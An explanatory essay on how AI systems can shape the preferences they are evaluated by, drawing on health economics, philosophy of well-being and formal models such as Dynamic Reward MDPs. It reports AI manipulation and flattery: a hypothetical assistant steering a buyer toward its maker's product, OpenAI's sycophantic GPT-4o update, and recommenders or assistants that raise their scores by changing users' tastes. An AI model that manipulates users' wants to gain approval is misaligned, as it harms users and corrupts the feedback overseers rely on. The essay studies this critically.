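# When AI Systems Shape the Preferences They Are Judged By

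## Judging a system by wants it helped to form

Developers and buyers commonly judge an AI system by whether its users get what they want. This measure is less reliable when the system, or the company that sells it, helped to form those wants. Users' satisfaction may then reflect good service, or wants that changed to fit the product. Economists have studied a similar problem in medicine since the 1970s. Doctors advise patients on how much care they need and also earn money by supplying it, and economists call the abuse of that position physician-induced demand.

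In a hypothetical case, the owner of a twelve-person company that sells bicycle parts online asks an AI assistant what the company needs from a customer-service tool. The assistant suggests answers at any hour, a connection to the order system and, above all, a high share of enquiries closed without staff. The owner adopts this list as the company's requirements (the criteria, written or unwritten, that a buyer applies to a system) and buys a product that meets them. Six months later, the owner rates the product nine out of ten and renews the contract.

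That nine could have come about in several ways. Perhaps the owner had been losing weekend orders for years to unanswered emails without ever putting the problem into words, and the conversation brought out a need that was already there. Perhaps the owner learned that a tool can be connected to the order system, and that without this connection it cannot answer most of the company's enquiries, which are about where a parcel is. Or perhaps the assistant steered the owner. Its maker also sells customer-service software that does well on automated closure and badly on technical advice. The assistant left technical advice off the list, and the owner, whose regular customers used to ring up to ask which chain fits which gears, stopped counting those calls as part of the service.

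The rating form comes back identical every time, and so does the renewal. The owner is not lying on it either. A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the product deserves nine out of ten for automated closure and three for technical advice. An owner who weights the two equally gives it a six, and an owner who cares only about closure gives it a nine. The software is the same, and the whole gain of three points comes from the weights. Satisfaction measures the fit between a product and a set of criteria, so a seller who wants a better score can improve the product or move the criteria, and the score carries no trace of which happened. (Moving the criteria can also be exactly the right thing to do. If the regular customers had in fact stopped ringing years ago, the owner who dropped technical advice was correcting a mistake.)

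### Alignment and human approval

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really desire. It also discusses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between aligning a system with instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. These can differ. The bicycle company preferred a tool that met its list, but it may have been in the company's interest to keep the customers who phone.

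In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the dominant view in the field, which is that a system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can. This view is attractive because it spares engineers from deciding what is good for other people and gives them something to measure. Welfare economists have relied on preferences for similar reasons. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) grants that declining to judge what is good for people protects pluralism, but warns that the assumptions behind this approach become fragile once AI systems shape the preferences they observe.

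Developers also use people's approval to train the systems themselves. They first pre-train a language model by exposing it to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The model can then write fluently, but it is not yet a very good assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a model at this stage the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the name, then keeps going with text about executive orders and trivia about the calendar.

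Further training turns such a model into an assistant, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train the model to follow users' questions. They then collect human judgements, typically by showing a rater two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer can win a comparison without being correct, since the rater only has to prefer it to the other answer.

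For mathematics and code, developers can train a system without relying on raters' taste by rewarding answers that a program has checked. But there is no such check for what a bicycle shop should want from its help desk.

Approval also matters after training, when a company decides which version to release and customers decide which product to keep paying for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model, released in April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before the release, the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the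 update, then began withdrawing it within days.

That episode shows that users can approve of answers that don't benefit them. It does not show that anyone's wants had changed, since the users may have enjoyed flattery all along. OpenAI's remedy, described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, which should catch answers that please users today and disappoint them next month. It would not help with the bicycle company, whose owner is still content after six months, and a longer period also gives wants more time to change.

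All these methods assume that the evaluator (the rater, user, buyer or public body that judges the system) has fixed standards. Tan and colleagues observe that most alignment methods assume static preferences, which they consider reasonable as long as people use the system only over short periods. The assumption is shaky even then. Lambert notes that raters' preferences shift as they label many examples in a row, while the modelling treats each label as independent of the last. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects older findings from decision research. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the odds are identical. Their stated preferences also vary with whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. These effects appeared even though nobody in the experiments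 was trying to sell anything. Looking at a system's outputs can likewise change the criteria that an evaluator applies to them, an effect called criteria drift.

Ordinary product testing also misses the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes defining a system's purpose from verifying that the system meets its specification. The company's new tool would pass verification whichever history is true, because the doubt is about the specification, which the assistant helped to write.

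### Four kinds of influence

Preference shaping is any effect, intended or not, that a system or its maker has on what a person or organisation wants. The term covers several different things, and people also confuse it with deception, which may not change what someone wants.

The most innocent way to shape what someone wants is to inform them about means to an end they already have. The owner wants to answer questions about parcels, learns that a connection to the order system makes this possible, and now wants the connection, but the original goal is unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls models of this sort of preference change doxastic, because a change in belief produces the change in preference. It distinguishes them from valuational models, in which a person's basic evaluations change. Tan and colleagues think that existing alignment techniques can be extended to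 doxastic change to some extent, by aiming at what a person would prefer with better information.

Changing what someone wants for its own sake is harder to deal with. Suppose that after months of conversation about efficiency, the owner no longer cares about running the shop that knows bicycles and would rather have a company with no help desk. No fact about software caused this change, so there is no fact to check. Tan and colleagues point out that when a person's values drift or adapt in this way, the change does not itself make the person better informed or more rational. Philosophers disagree about when satisfying such a want should count in anyone's favour; *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, for example, gives weight to whether the person can still revise it.

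A person's criteria of judgement can change while their ends and beliefs stay the same. The owner still wants good service and believes nothing false about any product, but has started to measure good service by the share of enquiries that the software closes without staff. Organisations seem especially open to this because "good service" is vague and a purchasing form requires specific criteria. Somebody has to choose those criteria, and has considerable freedom in doing so.

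Deceiving someone about results is different again. If the vendor's dashboard counts an enquiry as resolved whenever a customer gives up and closes the window, the owner's rating of nine is a mistake about the product, and we need only the owner's existing wants to show that.

One way to distinguish these is to imagine telling the owner everything and seeing what changes. The owner would abandon a rating of nine based on the dashboard after reading the real transcripts. The owner would also abandon a preference based on a false belief about means, but keep one based on a true belief. A criterion might or might not change. An owner who learns that regular customers are leaving might put technical advice back on the list, or might by now regard the closure rate as the whole point. A new end can persist however many facts the owner learns. Real influence will often be a mixture. The steering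 in the invented case worked by leaving an item off a list of true statements, which is partly a matter of information and partly a new criterion.

### Physician-induced demand

Of the four kinds of influence, only deception is obviously objectionable. Advisers routinely inform people, persuade them and help them refine their criteria, and clients pay them for it. Anyone who objects to influence therefore needs a way to distinguish the bad kind from ordinary advice, and health economists have one.

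The health economist Thomas McGuire reviewed the ways doctors can affect how much care patients receive. In one, which depends on the doctor knowing more than the patient, the doctor does something that influences the patient's preferences. In *Physician agency*, McGuire (2000) reserves the term "physician-induced demand" for this. By his definition, quoted in *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014), it occurs when a doctor influences what a patient asks for "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient".

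Both parts of the definition must hold. First, the doctor must influence demand. A surgeon who offers one operation on a take-it-or-leave-it basis may change how much surgery takes place without changing what the patient wants. Second, the influence must conflict with the doctor's own view of what is best for the patient. A doctor who persuades a reluctant patient to take tablets for high blood pressure has shifted demand, perhaps greatly, but meets only the first part of the definition. Johnson counts such influence among a doctor's responsibilities.

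Even a doctor who alone decides how much care a patient gets is not necessarily inducing demand, because the doctor may choose exactly what a fully informed patient would have chosen. The economist Victor Fuchs made this point in 1978, as The Incidental Economist's *Supplier-induced demand vs. supply-sensitive care* recounts. Induced demand is also not the same as unnecessary care, since an overworked doctor may steer patients towards too little care.

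The second condition depends on what the doctor believes. A surgeon who sincerely believes in a useless operation and talks hundreds of patients into it is therefore not inducing demand in McGuire's sense, even though the surgeon's sincerity does not help the patients. The definition covers disloyal advice but not honest error, which needs some other remedy.

The same idea extends to any provider, meaning a party that advises on a choice and gains from it. Inducement then means moving demand towards the provider's interest and away from what the provider thinks is best for the client. The influence part of this definition applies easily to AI, but the belief part is harder to apply because it is unclear whether an assistant has a view of the bicycle company's best interests. Its developer might have one, in the form of internal tests or staff opinion, and the misgivings of OpenAI's expert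 testers in 2025 were similar. But training on approval could also produce an assistant that recommends whatever criteria AI products find easy to meet because raters liked those answers, without anyone at the developer being aware of it. That would be preference shaping without inducement, though the owner would end up with the same list of criteria.

### The missing counterfactual

Ideally, Johnson writes, a researcher could compare the care a patient received with the amount the doctor thinks best for that patient, and treat the difference as evidence of inducement. But much of what determines the right treatment is missing from the data. Fuchs instead uses the choice of a fully informed patient as the benchmark, and *Comparison of health care utilization among patients affiliated and not affiliated with healthcare professionals in China* similarly defines overuse as care that patients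 would not need, or would turn down if they knew everything relevant. Researchers cannot directly observe what fully informed patients would choose, either.

For an AI system, the missing fact is what this evaluator would have wanted without the provider's influence. In the bicycle company's case, it is whether the owner would have given a six or a nine.

In the history where the owner learned about the order system, the company would have wanted a worse tool without the assistant. That comparison shows how much the assistant changed what the owner wanted, but judging whether the change was good requires another standard, such as what a well-informed client would choose. McGuire's second condition concerns a separate question, the provider's loyalty.

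It is also hard to say what would remain "without the provider's influence." An owner who had not consulted the assistant would have listened to a salesperson or copied a competitor. Kanwal and Tran argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, and if they are right, there is no uninfluenced want to recover. A usable counterfactual has to specify what replaces the assistant, such as a different assistant, a consultant with nothing to sell, or an afternoon spent reading the company's own telephone log.

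Asking the owner now is not much help, because the owner already judges by the new list. A note from the day before the first conversation would be better evidence, although six months of ordinary trading might have changed the owner's mind anyway. No one can observe the same company both with and without the assistant. But if chance decides which of a large number of companies consult the assistant, the average difference between the two groups' lists is an estimate of the assistant's effect.

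## Does satisfying a want count if the satisfier produced it?

Even if a study showed that the assistant changed what the bicycle company's owner wanted, that would leave open whether the owner is worse off and whether the rating of nine should count in the product's favour. Economists argued about the same issue with advertisers in the 1950s and 1960s. Philosophers have since proposed several standards for judging a changed want.

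### Galbraith and Hayek on learned wants

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith asked why rich countries still treated producing more goods as urgent. The usual answer was that people want the goods, and economists did not think it their job to ask where those wants came from. Galbraith argued that this answer fails if production also creates the wants. It does so passively, when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship.

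Galbraith imagines a man who wakes each morning to find that demons have given him a passion for silk shirts, or kitchenware, or orange squash. Anyone would be right to help him find these things. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and his shopping only stirred them up, he might do better with fewer demons. In another of Galbraith's images, which is close to physician-induced demand, a humanitarian keeps collecting money for more hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

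Galbraith concluded that we can't assume people are better off when production is higher, since they may be exactly as well off as before. He also drew a much bolder conclusion, that a demand which exists only because somebody contrived it has zero utility. This second conclusion requires the premise that a want is urgent only if it is "original with" the person who has it.

The economist Friedrich Hayek attacked this premise in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He accepted that most wants depend on what other people produce but denied that anything follows from it. He thought our innate wants probably go no further than food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to do it. If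 Galbraith's reasoning were valid, it would show that literature is worthless.

Hayek is right about this, and his point defeats the bold conclusion but not the modest one. Galbraith allowed that wants with bizarre or even immoral origins may deserve satisfying. He objected to a circular argument. If a publisher defends its novels only on the ground that readers want them, and readers want them only because of the publisher, the defence is empty even if the novels are splendid. A better defence would mention something else, such as what people get from reading them. Similarly, if an owner's criteria came from the assistant, the owner's rating of nine is not, on its own, evidence that the tool is good, though it doesn't show that the tool is bad either.

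The answer also depends on whether we count satisfied wants or unmet ones. Suppose a person has ten wants, eight of them met, and a firm creates two more and meets both. The person now has ten satisfied wants instead of eight, which is an improvement by the first count, but the number of unmet wants is still two. The philosopher Christoph Fehige later defended counting unmet wants, under the name antifrustrationism. On his view, creating a want and then meeting it does a person no good in itself.

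Hayek's other argument was that no single producer can in fact determine what people want. Every producer tries to influence consumers, but so do all its rivals, and their uncoordinated efforts are only one part of the surroundings in which people form their tastes. If a single producer could do so, Hayek conceded, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". Even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, he expected the example of other consumers to offset it soon enough.

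Hayek's confidence rested on rivalry between sellers and on people learning from one another, and both could be weaker with an AI assistant. A television advertisement competes with advertisements for rival products, and viewers who saw it can discuss it with each other. The owner's conversation with the assistant was private, no rival took part, and each answer responded to what the owner had just typed. Other shopkeepers might have corrected bad technical advice, though probably not if they had consulted the same assistant. Whether assistants do shift wants is a question for experiments.

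### Adaptive preferences

Even without persuasion, people's wants can also adapt to what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster starts from the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox would say it loses nothing by going without them. Elster objects that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because it cannot have them, so its opinion is not evidence that it loses nothing. He calls wants of this kind adaptive preferences.

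Elster distinguishes adaptation, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberately trying to want what one can have, as the Stoics recommended. He also distinguishes it from learning, and suggests that learned and adaptive preferences respond differently when the options change. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and has learned that the country suits them, will usually still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available, while someone who had merely adapted to living in the country will tend to switch to preferring the city.

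That suggests a practical test for the bicycle company. Suppose the owner stopped caring about technical advice because no affordable product gave it well. Somebody could lend the owner a tool that knows which chain fits which gears, free for a month. If the owner soon insists on good technical advice again, the earlier indifference was probably adaptation.

Adaptation makes satisfaction weaker evidence that a product serves its users well, because people end up satisfied whether or not it does. Suppose half of all products serve their users well, and 80% of users are happy with a good product and 20% with a bad one. Hearing from one happy user then raises the probability that the product is good from 50% to 80%. Now suppose wants adapt, so that 70% of the users of bad products are happy too. The same report then raises the probability only to about 53%.

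Still, 53% is more than 50%, and discounting what people say about their own lives is risky. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), objects to the habit of dismissing disabled people's reports of contentment as mere adaptation. People with few options may have adapted, or they may know something about their lives that observers don't. Elster's argument gives an evaluator a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't justify overruling the person.

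### Earlier wants or later ones

A single case makes the standards easier to compare. In January, a charity worker who writes reports for donors subscribes to an AI assistant to catch mistakes in reports the worker drafts alone. By July, the worker wants the assistant to write the reports and has moved to a more expensive plan to do this. In January, the worker would have rated a checking tool eight out of ten and a drafting tool three. In July, the worker rates the checking tool five and the drafting tool nine.

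The worker's basic preferences may not have changed. An economist who prefers to treat tastes as stable would look first for a change in how much effort the work takes. Drafts now take almost no effort, and the worker may always have valued a free evening more than a well-written paragraph. In that case, the worker has found a better way to get what they already wanted. The rest of this discussion assumes the harder case, in which the worker used to care about writing the reports and no longer does.

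The January wants are an appealing standard because the assistant had not yet influenced them, and by that standard the change was for the worse. But the same standard treats all learning as damage. Someone who hated opera at twenty and loves it at forty has no complaint against the friend who bought the tickets. The January wants were not free of influence either. As Hayek would point out, the worker may have wanted a checker because an advertisement showed one.

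A defender of earlier wants can reply that people also have wants about how they will change. The worker may have hoped to become a better writer, and would have welcomed new tastes that came with practice, but dreaded gradually giving up writing. An evaluator who considers those hopes has a standard that allows for growth. However, few people record in advance which changes they would accept.

Judging the tool by what the worker wants in July respects the person who has to live with it. Overruling those wants in favour of January wants the worker no longer has seems a strange kind of paternalism. By July the worker has also tried both arrangements, and John Stuart Mill thought that people who have experienced two pleasures should judge which is better.

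Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known case against counting such satisfaction. Somebody offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which will always be available for free. The drug gives no pleasure, and the craving does not hurt as long as you take the dose promptly. By a simple count of satisfied wants, the injection would greatly improve your life, but few people would accept it. Any standard that counts only later wants has the same weakness, because an influence that changes those wants thoroughly enough will always score well.

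Mill's argument is also weaker than it looks, because the worker has done more than try both options. The worker has spent the six months since January building a routine around the assistant, and so is not a neutral judge of it. Kanwal and Tran describe many experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their first preferences were weak or uncertain. They also cite research which found that people who have already invested in a failing course of action tend to persist with it.

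Parfit gave priority to wants about one's life as a whole, which he called global. An addict can want the morning dose and still prefer a life without the addiction. The charity worker could likewise say whether they want a working life that includes writing. This approach handles the drug case, but it does not help if the assistant has also changed the worker's view of a good working life.

### Judging by both sets of wants

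In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), the economists Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman tried to avoid choosing between people's tastes before advertising changed them and their tastes afterward. They asked whether advertising could be excessive by both standards, which would make the choice unnecessary.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their reasoning. Suppose a firm without rivals sells a software subscription, and serving an extra subscriber costs it nothing. To sell Q subscriptions, it must charge 20 − Q/10, so it earns most by charging 10 and selling 100, for a revenue of 1,000. It then spends 150 on a campaign that changes people's tastes, which lets it charge 22 − Q/10. Its best price is now 11, at which it sells 110 subscriptions for a revenue of 1,210. After paying for the campaign, it is 60 better off.

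The campaign added ten subscriptions. By the old tastes, they are worth about 9.50 each, or 95 in total, but they cost 150 to bring about, so society has lost 55. By the new tastes, they are worth about 11.50 each, or 115 in total, and society has still lost 35. The campaign was profitable because the hundred existing subscribers each paid 1 more than before, which transferred 100 from them to the firm without creating any value.

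For a small increase in advertising, the general result is that

change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (units already sold × rise in price),

whichever tastes the evaluator uses. A firm that maximises profit keeps advertising until a little more would add nothing to its profit. At that point the first term is zero. If more advertising would raise the price, the second term makes the whole expression negative, so a little less advertising would have been better for society. Profitability, Dixit and Norman conclude, is necessary but not sufficient for a small amount of such advertising to be socially desirable.

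The calculation applies one set of tastes to the situations before and after the campaign, so it leaves out any increase in how much the existing subscribers value what they already had. In the example, each of the hundred would now pay 2 more for the subscription. Adding that 200 to the 115 turns the campaign's loss into a gain of 165. Fisher and McGowan (1979) raised a similar objection in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, arguing that people may really value the prestige that advertising gives a product. Dixit and Norman (1979) published a reply, also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, in the same issue of the journal.

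There is good reason not to add the 200 automatically. Doing so compares how much people got out of the product under their old tastes with how much they get under their new ones, which can't be inferred from purchases. It would also reward a firm for strengthening people's cravings for something they already own, as Parfit's drug does. If the campaign instead taught subscribers about a useful feature they had overlooked, the 200 is a real gain. So the method still partly depends on knowing what kind of influence the campaign had.

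Shapiro (1980), commenting on *Advertising and Welfare*, found a separate gap in the argument that arises when there is more than one consumer. The argument assumes that the people who would value the product most by the new tastes already had it before the campaign, which is often false. If the ten new subscribers value the software at 20 each, the extra subscriptions are worth 200 by the new tastes, so the campaign was worth its cost of 150.

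The result also depends on a rise in price, but studies have found that advertising sometimes lowers prices, and many people use AI assistants for free. The main thing that carries over to AI is the method of looking for verdicts that hold under both the earlier and the later wants. The charity worker's two sets of wants conflict over drafting, so the method gives no answer there. But under both sets, an assistant that makes up figures for a donor report is presumably a bad one, and paying more for the same checking is presumably a loss.

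One could force an answer by averaging the January and July scores. With equal weights, checking scores 6.5 and drafting scores 6. If July counts twice as much as January, perhaps because the new wants will last longer, drafting wins by 7 to 6. Tan and colleagues mention proposals to combine a person's past, present and future preferences, but object that it is unclear how to weight them. Another problem with weighting by duration is that a provider could improve its score by changing people's wants early.

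### Fully informed wants

Another approach is to consider what the worker would want with all the facts, rather than what the worker wanted at either date. The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels wretched and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. For Railton, a person's good is what their fully informed self would want them to want, given their actual situation.

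This handles many ordinary cases well. The charity worker might not know that their unaided writing has got worse since January, or that donors have begun to find the reports bland. If learning this would make the worker go back to writing without help, the July rating depended on ignorance. If the worker wouldn't care, one objection to the rating no longer applies.

To compare whole ways of living, a fully informed self would need to know what each is like from the inside. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that no single point of view can hold all that knowledge. Part of living a sheltered life, for example, is not knowing the alternatives, so someone who knows them all cannot have that experience. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that a person who had absorbed so much experience might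 have a very different character. It is not obvious why the actual person should defer to someone so different.

Railton's version is partly protected, since the informed self gives advice suited to the actual person and does not impose its own tastes. An evaluator can avoid most of the trouble by correcting only the false beliefs that bear on a decision, such as a mistake about donors' reactions, without imagining a self who has lived every life. But this doesn't help when no false belief is involved, as when two equally well-informed people disagree about whether writing one's own reports matters.

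Tan and colleagues describe how an AI system might model a person as a reasoner with limited time, and so estimate what the person would come to want after thinking harder. Railton could stipulate that his adviser makes no mistakes and wants only what is best for Lonnie, but in practice the estimate of what the charity worker would want if informed would come from software whose developer earns more if the answer is "drafting".

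### Endorsement and history

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) looks at how people regard their own wants. Two addicts may both want a drug, but one wishes the craving would go away, while the other is glad to have it and would want to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. On this approach, the July want counts for more if the charity worker, on reflection, wants to be someone who leaves the writing to an assistant.

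Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order wants are simply more wants. If a first-order desire needs the approval of a second-order one, that approval seems to need approval too. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire decisively, after which further questions are pointless. He later described this as wholeheartedness, or having no restless urge to change. That may stop the regress, but a skilled influencer could produce the wholeheartedness as well. Frankfurt accepted this, holding that once a person identifies with a desire, its origin does not matter.

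John Christman disagreed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. The lack of resistance must not come from something that impairs reflection, such as hypnosis, and the person must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. The test depends on how a want arose, not on its content. It gives sensible results in the earlier cases, since an adult looking back will rarely mind that a teacher tried to make them like poetry, while most people would mind having been given Parfit's drug.

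The best objection is that the person judges the past by present standards, which the same influence may have shaped. By July the charity worker may see nothing wrong with an assistant that offered to rewrite the whole report each time it was asked for corrections. Christman's condition that reflection not be impaired rules out drastic methods, but it doesn't rule out repeated friendly offers, because they leave the person's ability to reflect intact.

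Other people can also inspect the history, which partly answers the objection. Human influence mostly leaves no transcript, but an assistant's side of six months of conversation is often on file. The worker could read it alongside a note of the January aims, or a colleague could read it and ask whether the worker would have objected at the time. The file may show that the worker asked for drafts in a busy week in March and was relieved by the result, or that the assistant made two hundred unrequested offers. This still takes judgement, but about events that somebody can check.

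### The charity worker by all five standards

| Standard | Verdict on the move from checking to drafting | Evidence needed | How a provider could tilt the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants before the influence | Worse: drafting scores 3, checking 8 | The January wants, with a record from January | Start influencing people before anyone makes the record, for instance in a free trial |
| Wants after the influence | Better: drafting scores 9, checking 5 | A rating in July | Change the wants thoroughly enough |
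| Both together | None, because the two sets disagree. They agree in rejecting invented figures | Both sets of wants | Change wants until the two sets share few verdicts |
| Fully informed wants | Better if the worker would still choose drafting after learning how donors react and how far their own writing has declined | Donors' reactions and a sample of the worker's unaided writing | Select the facts, or supply the estimate of what an informed worker would want |
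| Endorsement and history | Acceptable if the worker stands by both the want and the way it arose | The conversation log, and time to review it | Shape the standards that the worker brings to the review |

Customer surveys normally collect only the rating in the second row, which a provider can raise most directly by changing what customers want. Every other standard needs information that a satisfaction score leaves out, and three need a record from before or during the influence. Computer scientists have turned several of these standards into mathematical objectives for AI systems, but these objectives need the same evidence.

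The history standard seems the most useful of the five for judging a provider, because an evaluator can use it to distinguish a good teacher from a drug pusher even when both leave the person contented. It is less useful for judging how well the person's life is going, since a worker could acquire a want in an acceptable way and still be worse off for satisfying it. To judge that, the evaluator needs facts about donors and prose. None of the five standards settles a disagreement between informed people about whether writing one's own reports is worthwhile.

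### Aligning an assistant with its role

Tan and colleagues respond to problems like these by proposing that an AI system should aim to meet the normative standards that suit its social role, rather than to satisfy preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. On this view, an assistant still has to learn a person's preferences to help them, but satisfying those preferences no longer defines success.

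They argue that training with human feedback already works partly this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer meets a criterion, such as following the instructions or avoiding harm, rather than report what they would like for themselves. Their ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, which is the real target.

The good assistant they sketch does not presume to know what a person values, or assume that a preference from one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide without pretending to know which option is better. It recognises that someone's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help someone harm them. If the charity worker asked for a report in a busy week, this assistant would write it. It would not treat that week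 as proof that the worker had given up writing, and it might mention the January aim from time to time.

The proposal has a clear advantage over the July rating because a developer does not change what a good assistant should do by changing the worker's wants. But it does not fully replace the five standards. Tan and colleagues want an assistant to allow "normatively acceptable" forms of change in a person's values, and deciding which forms are acceptable requires a standard like Christman's.

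Providers could also shape the norms. A developer tells its raters, in written instructions, what a helpful answer is. The public can also come to expect every assistant to behave as a popular product does by default. If millions of people get used to receiving finished drafts, they may come to see a tool that only corrects their writing as unhelpful, and raters who share that expectation will mark it down. The norm would then have moved in the same direction as the charity worker did.

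Tan and colleagues want all the affected parties to negotiate the norms. They doubt that any developer could afford to build an impartially benevolent system, since even those with a public-spirited mission need to raise capital. They see it as a strength of their approach that largely self-interested parties can agree to it. But self-interest also gives developers a reason to push for norms that their products already meet, and developers would come to the negotiation with more money and technical knowledge than most users.

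The proposal still has some use. A written norm has a date and often a known author, so people can trace how it changed more easily than they can trace a change in one user's taste. Hayek's argument about rivalry suggests also checking how many independent parties helped shape the norm. Medical associations write codes of ethics for their own members, and patients have reason to trust such a code most where it costs doctors money. A norm that assistants should not offer to rewrite a report when someone has asked only for corrections would cost a developer some sales of its more expensive plan. Developers who accept such a norm are unlikely to have invented it to suit themselves.

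## Formal models of AI systems that can change users' preferences

Computer scientists can turn a standard such as "judge the system by the person's earlier wants" into an objective, a formula that scores everything an AI system might do. They can then calculate which behaviour would score highest. This often exposes problems that are hard to see from the wording of the standard, because the highest-scoring behaviour may be one nobody considered when choosing it.

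### Recommender systems and natural change

The idea grew out of work on recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show someone. Developers have designed most of these systems to serve what the user wants now, but increasingly train them to maximise engagement over a longer period. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) pointed out that, as a side effect, a system that plans ahead can increase engagement by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content exists for them.

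The researchers proposed that a company estimate how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it. The company already has records of what it showed people and what they picked. It can use these to train a model that infers users' current tastes and predicts how those tastes would change under a different recommender.

Tastes also change on their own, so the company needs a baseline. The ideal baseline would be how people's tastes develop when they can see all the available content and have time to take it in. Nobody has data on such people, so the researchers used a recommender that picks items at random and called the changes under it "natural preference shifts". They then trained a recommender to choose items that users would value according to three sets of tastes: their current ones, their original ones, and the ones they would have developed under the random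 recommender.

They tested this on simulated users. A recommender that planned ahead to maximise ordinary engagement scored 7.49 based on users' current tastes, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. Based on users' original tastes, the planning recommender scored −0.08 and the other scored 1.99. The planning recommender had pleased users more by changing their tastes. Training on all three sets lowered the score based on current tastes to 5.28 but raised the score based on original tastes to 6.21.

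These figures show that the method can reduce steering where it exists, but not that real platforms steer users, because the researchers designed the simulation to reward steering. The learned model was also least accurate for the ordinary, manipulative recommender, where a company would most need accuracy. When the researchers used that model to train this recommender, it estimated the total over all three sets at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. For the recommender trained on all three sets, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the ordinary one.

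The baseline is also debatable. A year of random videos would itself affect someone, perhaps by putting them off videos altogether. A recommender that got a user interested in chess would lose points, since the user would probably not have discovered chess from random videos. The researchers accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the problem to AI systems in general. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, allows the person behind the scores to change. It has five parts:

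- S is the set of possible states of the outside world, and sₜ is the state at step t.
- Θ is the set of possible cognitive states of the person, and θₜ is the one they are in at step t. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges the system, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, and aₜ is the action it takes at step t.
- T is the transition function. It gives the probability of each possible next pair, sₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁, given sₜ, θₜ and aₜ. Because aₜ is on that list, the system's actions can change the person as well as the world.
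- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to the system taking action aₜ in state sₜ and ending up in state sₜ₊₁.

A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the system tries to maximise its score.

A person can judge a step from a cognitive state they are not in at the time. Someone sober, for example, can have firm views on whether friends should let them drive when drunk. So the same step can have several scores, and whoever writes the objective has to decide which θ to use. An obvious choice is to score each step by the person's judgement at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

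total = sum of R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over steps t = 0 to H − 1, using θ = θₜ at each step.

Recommenders that learn from clicks over a long period roughly follow this objective, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment.

### Influencing against serving, in two steps

Suppose the charity worker's assistant can spend each session either correcting a report or persuading the worker that nobody reads reports closely. Persuasion makes the worker easy-going for the next session, and correcting a report makes the worker demanding again. The scores below come from an example by Carroll and colleagues that does not involve a charity worker.

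| | Correct the report | Persuade the worker to expect less |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a demanding worker | 5 | 0 |
| Score from an easy-going worker | 25 | 20 |

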